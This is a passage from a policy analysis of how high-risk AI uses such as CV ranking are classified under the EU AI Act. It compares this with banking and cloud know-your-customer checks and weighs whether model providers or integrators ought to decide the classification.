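Judge and Kashyap (2024) write that the US rules affect everyone who uses financial services and can affect who has access to them. They add that the rules can impinge on civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent, and that there is extremely little public or academic debate about the rules.

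In February 2025 FATF, the international standard-setter, tried to correct some of this overcaution by changing its standards to promote financial inclusion (FATF, 2025). Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. This makes lower-risk customers cheaper to serve, but banks still fear being fined. The bank in the example would close the money-transfer account even if the checks were free, because the expected fine alone was five times what the account earned.

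A foundation model provider that faced large fines for missing high-risk uses could likewise refuse every start-up with a hiring product and present that policy as responsible.

### Checks by computing providers

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government extend know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. The rules would apply only to customers whose total computing operations reached a set threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the rules would at first have covered a handful of models.

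A computing provider would have to:

- verify the customer's identity, directors and beneficial owners;
- obtain a general description of what the customer wants the computing power for;
- watch for changes in use that don't fit that description;
- report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because they appear on a sanctions list or their funding is unclear;
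- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The provider can measure the main trigger itself, because it bills customers for the hours they use its chips and can convert those hours into a total number of operations without opening anyone's files. The stated purpose is much harder to check. Egan and Heim acknowledge that training a model and running one can both take enormous computing power, so the provider may not know which the customer is doing. They suggest looking at how the customer has connected the chips, since the two tasks tend to need different arrangements.

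Customers could also split a large project among several providers, much as people split cash deposits. To detect this, providers would have to share information about their customers, and US competition law may restrict that.

The proposal covers the development of the most capable models, not their later use. An integrator can build a CV-ranking tool on M's existing model without training anything large, so the integrator would never reach the threshold.

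### What became of the US cloud rule

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed something similar but broader. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would make US cloud companies identify every foreign customer before opening an account. They would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identify any beneficial owner, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. The companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

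Under the proposal, a cloud company would need procedures that offer redress to customers whose identity it could not verify, and it could allow them restricted access while it continued to check. Many people whose bank accounts are closed lack such protection.

The department had not finalized the rule by May 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's part on AI training, but an older order on identifying cloud customers remained in effect.

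The department has since adopted a separate rule aimed at companies from certain countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls previously restricted shipments of advanced chips but did not stop data centres abroad from renting out access to them. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

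The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. An exporter therefore needs to know who the data centre's customers are and how much computing power they use, but not whether they use it to design medicines or rank job applicants.

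### How OpenAI checks security researchers

Some AI companies now verify customers before giving them sensitive capabilities, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. A request to find weaknesses in a piece of software can look the same whether it comes from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it, so it helps to know who is asking.

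OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and in April added further levels of access for people who could show that they defended computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's principle is to give defenders broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

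Individuals must pass a government ID check to join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that they need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Organisations apply through a separate process.

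People who don't qualify keep ordinary access to ChatGPT, so a researcher whom OpenAI wrongly turns down loses some capabilities rather than the whole service. Excessive caution therefore does less harm than it does in banking. M would struggle to do the same for hiring, because ranking CVs only requires reading text and comparing it with a description, and almost every customer needs those abilities for something else.

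OpenAI also requires members to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. An ID check can't show whether a member obeys this rule, and a real security consultant could still examine a competitor's system without permission. But the check does make the consultant easier to trace afterwards, which may discourage some people.

### A trustworthy customer can have a high-risk use

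Checks on customers work best when the danger depends largely on who the customer is. A sanctioned arms dealer is a risk to a bank whatever the account is for. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers things that honest, well-run organisations do every day. This table compares a customer's rating with the status of its use.

| Customer | Likely rating as a customer | What it does with the model | Status under the AI Act |
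|---|---|---|---|
| A long-established hospital | Low risk | Ranks applicants for nursing jobs | High-risk |
| The same hospital | Low risk | Translates leaflets about visiting hours | Not high-risk |
| A new company with unclear owners | High risk | Ranks applicants for employers | High-risk |
| The same company | High risk | Translates restaurant menus | Not high-risk |

M learns nothing about the use from the rating in any of these cases. M could verify the hospital's registration, directors and bank details and still not know that its personnel department had started using a chatbot to score nurses. If M checked customers rated low-risk less closely, as a bank does, it would check the hospital least closely.

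A customer's identity gives some clues about its product. A company that calls itself a recruitment software firm probably has a product related to hiring, although not every hiring product is high-risk. A record of the customer's identity could also help an authority find someone to question after a complaint, even if M never tried to classify the product.

The more useful parts of a bank's procedure are asking customers about their purpose and monitoring them to check the answer. M could easily ask each business customer what its product does, but to check the answer, it would have to look at what the customer sends to the model.

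### The privacy cost of watching use

A bank can monitor an account using the amounts, dates and names of payers and payees that it already needs to process payments. A large transfer from an unexpected country stands out without anyone reading the customer's letters. M has similar information about the number and length of requests, but a customer that ranks 500 CVs may look much like one that translates 500 CVs. M would have to examine the text to tell them apart.

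That text is often about people who never chose to deal with M. A nurse who applies to the hospital might mention an illness to explain a gap in employment. To protect the nurse from an unchecked ranking tool, M would have to inspect the nurse's application, and perhaps keep part of it as evidence. Integrators also object because M could see the instructions that make their products work and might sell a competing product.

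Egan and Heim expected computing providers to meet this resistance. Many cloud companies compete by promising privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim therefore limited their scheme to information the provider already had, such as chip hours. There is no comparable measurement that would show a provider that a customer is ranking job applicants.

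Software could scan requests so that employees would not have to read most of them, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose M has 1,000 business customers, of which 20 rank job applicants, and its software classifies each customer correctly 90% of the time. The software would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. M would have to investigate 116 companies to find 18, and would still miss two. If M feared a large fine more than losing a few customers, it might refuse all 116 without investigating.

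### When customers resell access

M often doesn't deal directly with the company that uses its model. It may supply the model through a cloud company, which sells access to I, and I then sells a ranking tool to D. M's customer is then the cloud company, and M could check that company perfectly and still learn nothing about I or D.

The US cloud proposal would address this by making the original supplier answer for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would have to identify its own customers under a written programme. The US supplier would have to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request and certify it every year. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not corrected a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. As in Recommendation 17, the supplier could have another firm do much of the checking but would remain responsible for it.

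This works for identity because each company in the chain can pass the same few facts upwards, such as a name and address, and they mean the same thing to the reseller and the supplier. How a model is used, however, can change at every step. Suppose the cloud company resells a general model, I turns it into a tool for sorting CVs into a database, and D finds a way to make the tool score applicants. The description that reaches M may describe I's product accurately but be wrong about how D uses it.

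Cutting off a reseller is also a much blunter measure than closing one customer's account. If M discovered that D had misused I's database tool, it could ask I to stop supplying D. If I refused, M could end I's access to the model, but that would also take the tool away from I's other customers. There might be 499 of them, all using it as intended.

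## Should the foundation model provider decide?

A foundation model provider that can cut off a reseller and all its customers has a lot of power over the supply chain. Regulators could use that power by requiring the provider to decide whether each product built on its model is high-risk. EU governments proposed something close to this in 2022, and the European Commission's draft guidelines have revived part of the argument.

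### Few firms with a lot of expertise

There are far fewer model providers than integrators or deployers. Cen and colleagues started their map of the supply chain from 36 providers. If those providers classified everything built on their models, an authority could inspect how a few dozen companies make decisions without having to find every small firm with a hiring product. HMRC gained a similar advantage when it made clients responsible for determining contractors' tax status.

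M can also afford lawyers and engineers that an integrator with 80 employees can't, and it would see the same kinds of product repeatedly. Two integrators with nearly identical CV summarisers might now disagree about whether their products are "preparatory", but M would probably give both the same answer. M's knowledge of the model would help most where a supposedly neutral summary might favour some applicants.

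In a 2023 policy brief, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued that model developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because companies further down the chain often lack the access and money to deal with the risks. This is a good argument for making M do some of the safety work, but a weaker one for making M classify products, because M can have plenty of money and still not know what its customers are selling.

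### Thousands of uses that M can't see

In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response to the European Commission, the software industry association BSA argues that providers of general-purpose systems may not be able to effectively control, or even see, what their customers do, so the company that chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it. BSA's members would bear some of the duties it objects to, but BSA is right that a model provider often can't tell a hiring product from a harmless one without reading the customer's data.

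Even if M knew every use, it couldn't give its model one correct label. OpenAI argued this in a 2022 white paper for EU officials, saying that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself but had capabilities that people could use in high-risk ways. If M labelled the whole model high-risk, a menu translator would get the same label as a tool that ranks nurses.

M would also struggle to carry out the high-risk duties without a particular use in mind. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that a representative dataset has to reflect the distribution of a population. For a nurse-ranking tool, that population might be applicants for nursing jobs, while for a credit-scoring tool it would be loan applicants. M can't choose the right population for a model that serves both, or design human oversight for a decision that nobody has described to it.

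Small developers have a different worry. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from a trade association for small technology firms, asks the Commission to confirm that a system's class depends on its stated purpose, not on the theoretical capabilities of the underlying model. Suppose I sold a tool that turned recordings of meetings into minutes. The model could also score job applicants, but my customers would have no way to use it for that. ACT wants responsibility to go to whoever has genuine control over the risk, which for this tool would mostly be me.

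Not all civil society groups have asked for more duties on M. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, told the Commission that general-purpose models may become high-risk when deployed, even if the original provider never intended it. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, CDT Europe wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities.

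Open-weight models are the hardest case for upstream classification. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, modify and privately run a copy. If M does this, it can't cut off I's access by closing an account, and it may never learn that I exists. M might stop publishing its models if the law made it responsible for every copy. Exempting open-weight models would let an integrator that disliked M's questions switch to one.

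The AI Act only partly deals with this problem. The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a company that publishes an open-weight model needs a written agreement with any integrator that uses it in a high-risk system, even if the integrator downloaded the model without telling the company.

### The Council's attempt in 2022

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed on a version that added a category for "general purpose AI". Kretschmer and colleagues explain that this category would have covered any system whose provider intended it to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions, so that people could use it in many contexts.

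The provider of a general-purpose AI system that "may" serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. This would have applied even if the provider supplied only a pre-trained model or the customer planned to train it further. The Commission would have had the power to adapt the requirements for these systems.

M could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. It had to do so in good faith and have no reason to believe that anyone might misuse the system.

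This meant M had to either prepare for every high-risk use or ban them all. It might have been willing to support a hospital that wanted to test a triage tool carefully, but not a hundred start-ups with hiring products. Under the Council's text, however, M could not escape the duties by excluding hiring alone. To avoid them, it had to turn away the hospital as well. For most model providers, banning all high-risk uses would have been much cheaper than preparing for them.

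The good-faith condition would have stopped M from banning hiring in its terms while advertising to recruiters. But it would also have discouraged providers from learning how customers used their models. If I had asked M's support team for help with ranking nurses, M would have had reason to expect misuse, and its exclusion might have failed. A provider that never read such messages could have claimed good faith more easily. A court might not have accepted deliberate ignorance, but it would have had to distinguish it from the ordinary ignorance of a company with thousands of customers.

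The European Parliament instead proposed that developers of "foundation models" reduce reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they couldn't remove. M would have had to consider hiring as a possible use, but its duties would not have depended on whether a particular customer had a hiring product.

The final Act is closer to the Parliament's approach, with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. For example, M must give integrators documentation about the model's capabilities and limits, but it doesn't have to find out whether I's product ranks applicants. The chapter has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable a year later.

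### When M sells a chatbot

Despite the separate chapter, M may still have to decide whether some systems are high-risk. For example, it may sell offices a finished chatbot as well as selling integrators access to its model. The chatbot is an AI system, so M is its provider and has to classify it. Two rules determine how much M can achieve by excluding high-risk uses.

The older rule is the last subparagraph of Article 25(2). Suppose D turns M's chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. M would normally have to help D comply, but not if M has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Unlike the Council's 2022 text, Article 25(2) doesn't mention good faith or what M had reason to believe.

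In the amended text that the European Commission publishes, "this paragraph" does not apply when there is a clear exclusion. Read literally, that would also cancel the sentence releasing the original provider from its role when someone else becomes the provider. The legislature probably meant to remove only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, since the rest of the subparagraph mentions only those.

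Under the newer rule, paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of a general system's intended purpose unless its provider consistently excludes them. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service won't help if M's examples or product positioning promote it. M has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

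The table shows how the two rules combine if D uses the chatbot to rank applicants.

| How M presents the chatbot | Class before D uses it | D's position | Does M have to help D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk | Deployer | Yes, as provider of a high-risk system |
| Terms exclude hiring, but the website shows recruiters using it | High-risk | Probably deployer | Yes, as provider of a high-risk system |
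| Every document limits it to drafting and translation, but none forbids changing it into a high-risk system | Not high-risk | New provider | Yes, under Article 25(2) |
| Every document excludes high-risk uses and forbids such changes | Not high-risk | New provider | No |

The rules fit together if we first apply paragraph 12 to determine whether the chatbot was already high-risk when M sold it. D can make it high-risk by changing its purpose only if it wasn't already, and Article 25(2) matters only then. M can't market the chatbot to recruiters and also use a disclaimer to avoid all responsibility for recruitment.

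The second row is still awkward for D. M's terms told D that the chatbot was not for hiring, so D might expect to become the provider if it used the chatbot for hiring anyway. If an authority later found that M's marketing had made the chatbot high-risk all along, D would probably have been a deployer instead. But M might have thought its disclaimer was enough and never written the instructions D needed to meet a deployer's duties.

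In the last row, D also has to complete a conformity assessment for a system it didn't build, with no right to M's help under Article 25(2), and it would be breaking M's terms. A careful employer would choose another product, but M's exclusion of the use would not make applicants any safer if a careless employer carried on.

### Is paragraph 12 a test of purpose or capability?

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) concludes that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider takes clear steps to exclude them. DLA Piper thinks this may be hard to do, because many providers of general-purpose AI mention human resources, recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing. William Fry, another law firm, similarly warns in *EU publishes draft guidelines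 on classification of high risk AI systems* that exclusions in a contract won't protect providers unless they back them up consistently in practice.

Business groups reacted strongly to the draft EU guidelines, fearing that they would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

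BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that paragraph 12 turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA reasons that a general-purpose system can by nature do many things, and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. In its view, Article 25 already solves the problem by making the company that changes a system's purpose solely responsible as provider.

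This objection overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 is about how M describes and limits its system, and M can exclude hiring in all its materials even if the chatbot can still read a CV. BSA also reads Article 25 too broadly. It argued in its consultation response that any high-risk use by a downstream company changes the system's purpose. But if M advertised the chatbot for every office task, including hiring, D would not change the chatbot's purpose by using it for hiring.

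The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raised a better objection in a July 2026 statement. It pointed out that the Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside a system's intended purpose. Paragraph 12, however, uses foreseeability to bring a use within that purpose. A provider could easily be unsure whether an unwelcome but predictable use falls inside or outside the intended purpose.

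They can be reconciled if the foreseeability sentence only helps to identify which uses a vague offer covers. Ranking applicants would then be an offered use, not misuse, if M offers its chatbot for any task, but it would be misuse if M consistently excludes hiring, however foreseeable it is. But the draft introduces foreseeable uses with "in particular", which leaves room for a wider reading. The Commission could fix this with an example.

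The parties also ask for different rules on contractual exclusions. BSA asks the Commission to accept a system as not high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. That standard would be low, because M could truthfully say that it had not designed its chatbot specifically for hiring and still sell it to personnel departments across Europe. ACT asks for a narrower rule, under which a provider is safe if it consistently limits a product's purpose across its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. This would protect the integrator with the meeting tool, but not a provider whose disclaimer contradicts its other materials.

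The DIHK asked for sample wording and a checklist, which would help small firms in particular. It also wants companies to be able to rely on a self-assessment if they documented their systems openly and in good faith, with sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. This would spare honest companies a fine for a reasonable mistake, but it would also give providers less reason to check a self-assessment that suits them.

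The Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, so paragraph 12 could still change.

### What model providers' terms allow

Large model providers already include rules about sensitive uses in their terms, but these rules don't follow the AI Act's division between high-risk uses and the rest. Three policies from 2024 and 2025 show how providers dealt with hiring. Providers revise such policies often, so the details may have changed.

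| Policy | What it required for hiring |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes employment decisions without human review |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, in areas such as employment, without human supervision |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved, but only where the output reaches consumers |

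These policies all allowed ranking applicants on conditions and left the customer to arrange the review. Under Anthropic's policy, a tool whose output only recruiters saw might not even have had to meet the conditions.

Such a condition can protect applicants, but human review doesn't by itself take a ranking tool out of the high-risk class. CDT Europe thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that it can, and wants more emphasis on automation bias, the tendency of human reviewers to rely too heavily on a system's output. A recruiter with 200 applications and one afternoon may approve the ranking without reading many CVs.

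If M used terms like these for a general chatbot, it would therefore have a problem under paragraph 12, because allowing hiring decisions with human review hardly excludes high-risk uses consistently. M probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption in Article 25(2) either, because terms that allow supervised ranking of applicants don't clearly state that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

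M could accept that the chatbot is high-risk. But the draft classifies the system as a whole, so on a literal reading even an office that used the chatbot only to write letters would become the deployer of a high-risk system. M would also have to prepare documentation for every listed use it had not excluded. Banning all the uses in Annex III would look far more attractive. M could then remove the recruiters from its website and, if there was enough demand, sell employers a separate, properly documented product.

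That might be a good result if M built the separate product. If M only introduced the ban, it would be acting like a bank that closes the accounts of every money-transfer business.

### Does M gain anything by finding out?

Paragraph 12 gives M a reason to make its documents consistent, but not to find out what its customers do, because M can meet the standard by checking its own brochures. Article 25(2) doesn't give M a reason to find out either, since M's exclusion works whether or not it asks a customer about hiring.

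An invented example shows the effect on M's profit. M has 100 customers with hiring-related products, and each customer earns it €5,000 a year. M's terms exclude high-risk uses, but 20 of the products are high-risk anyway. Asking a customer what its product does costs €200, and we assume for now that customers answer honestly. Giving one integrator the documentation and test access it needs for a high-risk product costs €15,000.

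| What M does | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| Never asks | €500,000 |
| Asks, then drops the 20 high-risk customers | €380,000 |
| Asks, then helps the 20 high-risk customers | €180,000 |
| Refuses all hiring products | €0 |

The model provider does best if it never asks customers whether their products are high-risk. Once it knows that a product is high-risk, it must either lose the customer or pay for the help that Article 25(4) requires. If it kept the customer without providing that help, its staff's emails to the customer could show that it knew about the product and undermine its claim that it excludes high-risk uses.

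A law could change this by penalising M for failing to ask. In the example, never asking is worth €120,000 more to M than asking and dropping the 20 customers. If an authority discovered 40% of the high-risk customers that M had missed, a fine above €15,000 for each would make asking the better choice. If it discovered only 5%, the fine would have to exceed €120,000. Because the questions are cheap, M would still prefer asking to refusing all 100 customers, but this would change if finding out about each customer cost more than €4,000.

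Model provider M still has no incentive to help just because the integrator asks. M loses €10,000 a year on each high-risk customer it supports, so the integrator would have to pay at least that much extra for the documentation. Some integrators would pay, because they can't lawfully sell a ranking tool without understanding the model inside it. A small firm with few customers might not be able to afford it.

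The assumption that customers will answer honestly may also fail. If M drops every customer that admits to ranking applicants, the next company that does so will describe its product as document search. M would get better answers if an honest customer could keep its access and buy the help it needed. M could then ask what the product does and whom it affects without having to decide whether the use is high-risk.

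Sometimes the model provider already knows enough that no questionnaire is necessary. If its engineers spend three months helping the integrator train the model to rank nurses, the provider can't plausibly say it couldn't see the final use. It still sees only one product, and the integrator still decides what recruiters see on their screens. But a law that excused the provider for what it couldn't see would have no reason to excuse it here, whatever its standard terms said about hiring.

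## Should the integrator decide?

The main argument for leaving the classification where the AI Act puts it is that the integrator chooses what the product is for and what recruiters see, even if the model provider's engineers help to train the model. The integrator wrote the instructions that turned the provider's model into a ranking tool, so it doesn't need a questionnaire or access to anyone's messages to know that the tool ranks people.

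The integrator can also act on the classification. If its lawyers conclude that a suitability score makes the product high-risk, it can add the testing and logging that a high-risk system needs, or remove the score. The deployer can't make either change to a product it has bought.

The integrator can also classify its tool once for every customer. If it sells the tool to 500 employers and each spends €2,000 on legal advice about how to classify it, they spend €1 million in total and probably don't all reach the same answer. But if the integrator gets the classification wrong, the mistake affects applicants at all 500 employers.

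### A rule from product safety

The AI Act's approach comes from EU product safety law, in which the manufacturer states what a product is for and that purpose determines which rules apply. For example, an app that shows a runner's heart rate is an ordinary consumer product. If the manufacturer offers the same app for detecting heart disease, it becomes a medical device. The manufacturer then works out the device's risk class and shows that the device meets the requirements for that class.

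This system suits products that one company designs and many people buy. A hospital can't test every thermometer from scratch, and an authority can hold one manufacturer to what it wrote in the instructions.

The comparison with medical devices also reveals two weaknesses in the AI Act. An outside body has to check most medium- and high-risk medical devices before sale, and it can dispute the manufacturer's choice of class. A hiring tool doesn't normally need an outside check even if it is high-risk, so I can sell it without anyone else having looked at the label. (A device manufacturer can also escape the check by wrongly choosing the lowest class.)

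The other weakness is that the AI rules are new. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) point out in *Self-Service or Not?* that the current medical device rules build on decades of practice under an earlier directive. The AI Act has little precedent, which leaves more room for interpretation. A thermometer manufacturer can look at how others classified theirs, but I can't yet do that for a CV summariser.

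### The objection that companies can exempt themselves

The European Commission's original draft treated every system whose purpose was listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council and the European Parliament each wanted exceptions. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Under the Parliament's text, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A developer that thought its system posed no significant risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

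In September 2023 more than 115 civil society groups, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked legislators to reject both versions. Their joint statement, Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, objected that a company subject to the law would get "the power to unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them".

The groups predicted that nobody would be sure which systems were high-risk and that member states would interpret the category differently. They also predicted that authorities wouldn't have enough resources to monitor developers' self-assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic safety requirements, putting responsible ones at a disadvantage. EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) adds that this is to be expected because companies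 have a profit incentive to understate the risks of their systems.

They were right about the incentive, but their remedy of restoring the Commission's draft would have solved only part of the problem. Under that draft, the provider would still have had to decide whether its product was on the list, and a company could have called its ranking tool "document search" just as easily. The draft would also have imposed the full duties on software that only checks whether an applicant's professional licence is valid.

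The final Act kept the exceptions but made them narrower than those in either proposal. It also dropped the Parliament's three-month review. Instead, the provider must document its reasons and register the system, and an authority can overrule the provider later.

For hiring tools, the ban on exempting systems that profile people answers much of the objection. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that AI systems used in recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profile people in some way. If that is right, few of the products that most worried the civil society groups can lawfully use an exception.

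The prediction about resources has held up better. Member states were so slow to set up enforcement authorities that the EU gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Review by an authority does little to answer the objection if the authority has hardly any staff.

### The fight over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them was a "disproportionate compliance burden". Providers would still have had to document their assessments, and authorities could still have asked to see them.

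This argument assumes that the provider classified its system correctly. If the integrator wrongly exempts its ranking tool, the tool may pose a significant risk, and registration is one of the few ways for anyone else to find out. An authority can't ask for the integrator's assessment if it doesn't know that the tool exists.

The burden of registration was also small by the Commission's estimate, given in a staff document circulated by the Council of the EU. The Commission started with about 222,750 companies that use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10% of those developers have a system in a high-risk area, and that at most a fifth of those could claim an exception. This left 1,485 companies. Each would spend about 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour, so abolishing the requirement would save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total. The Commission expected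 all its AI amendments together to save at least €297 million a year, about 2,000 times as much.

The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, opposed the change, warning that it would significantly weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions unduly to avoid public scrutiny. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also thought it would make it harder for deployers to check what they were buying. Without an entry in the database, the deployer would have to rely on what the integrator chose to tell it.

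Other critics objected to the way the Commission had prepared the whole package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, rejected the claim that the changes were merely technical and needed no impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. The registration estimate, for example, counts the hours that companies would save but not the hours that authorities would spend looking for exempt systems.

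Industry groups generally wanted a lighter law. EAIF (2025), for example, asked the EU to remove or narrow provisions that added burden without making anyone safer, and complained that the Act's vague terms created uncertainty for providers. That complaint is fair, but when a company is unsure whether an exception applies, most of its work is in the assessment, and the Commission's proposal would have kept the assessment.

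A better argument for abolishing registration was that only providers that admit their product is on the list have to register, which gives a nervous provider a reason to deny it. But abolishing the duty would have hidden the candid providers too, and authorities would have lost a ready-made list of places to start. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty in July 2026, with a shorter form.

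### What a "not high-risk" label is worth

Registration costs about €100, but the high-risk duties cost far more. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, cites an estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product at a company with 50 employees. The estimate dates from 2021, before the Act took its final form, so the real cost may be quite different.

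A typical German AI start-up could spend a tenth to a fifth of all the money it had raised from investors on making one product comply. The institute found that the median amount raised was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk class.

The label also affects I's sales. I's salespeople can tell D that the tool "only prepares applications", so D would avoid a deployer's high-risk duties. Osborne Clarke expects some pressure in the other direction, because customers won't buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. This is plausible for a bank with its own lawyers. A small employer is more likely to be glad to avoid the duties, and may never ask how I classified the tool.

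The exceptions use ordinary words such as "preparatory", and an integrator can describe its own system to match them. This table shows that such a description does little to settle whether a deployment is high-risk.

| What I's brochure says | What the recruiter sees | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepares applications for review" | CVs in a standard format, in order of arrival | May be exempt |
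| "Prepares applications for review" | CVs in a standard format, best matches first | High-risk |
| "Highlights key information" | Dates and qualifications in bold | May be exempt |
| "Highlights key information" | The experience that best fits the vacancy in bold | Probably high-risk |

An authority that read only the brochure couldn't tell the first two products apart. It would have to use the tool, or at least see a screenshot.

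The integrator can also change the product itself to fit an exception, and this is often a good thing. If it removes the score from a hiring tool and lists CVs in order of arrival, the tool has less influence over applicants' chances, as the legislature intended. But recruiters may pay more for a tool that tells them whom to interview. The integrator would then have a reason to keep the ranking and change only the description, or to sell the tool with the score switched off and show customers how to switch it on. In the second case, it would struggle to argue that a feature it had built and demonstrated was not part of the product's purpose.

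Companies can manipulate numbers as well as words. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and give the example of choosing a convenient definition of probability. Suppose a hiring tool processes 200,000 CVs a year and wrongly buries one good application in every 1,000 CVs. The integrator could report a 0.1% chance of harm per CV, which sounds small, even though the tool harms about 200 people a year. The integrator could also avoid collecting data on buried applications and then report that it had never observed one.

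Such calculations wouldn't help I to claim an exception under the Commission's draft guidelines, but a court could give more weight to the Act's words about "significant risk". A provider could also use the same methods later to assess the risks of a system it accepts is high-risk.

### Can companies get the answer right?

Some systems would be mislabelled even if nobody gained from it. The white paper *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) assessed 106 AI systems under drafts of the Act and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The paper discusses unclear cases in employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

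These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The analysis did not take the Article 6(3) exceptions into account, and most of the systems came from industry. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, some results were also unclear because the researchers lacked system details that the provider would have had.

In its 2026 study, the institute applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups. It collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from their websites, had five language models vote on the class of each use, and then had human experts review the results. The experts couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11%. This doesn't prove that classification has become easier since 2023, because the two studies covered different products and used different methods.

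Of the remaining 559 start-ups, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but the institute's figure is a share of start-ups, not of applications. The study classified each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups had about four uses each, so a company with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counted as high-risk. The study also ignored the Article 6(3) exceptions, which would have lowered the figure.

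In some cases the experts were unsure because the website left out a fact that the provider must already know. For instance, they couldn't tell whether a news-monitoring agent wrote its own text or only found articles. In other cases they were unsure because the answer depended on the customer. A system that analyses batteries might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, but not elsewhere. Software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of employees.

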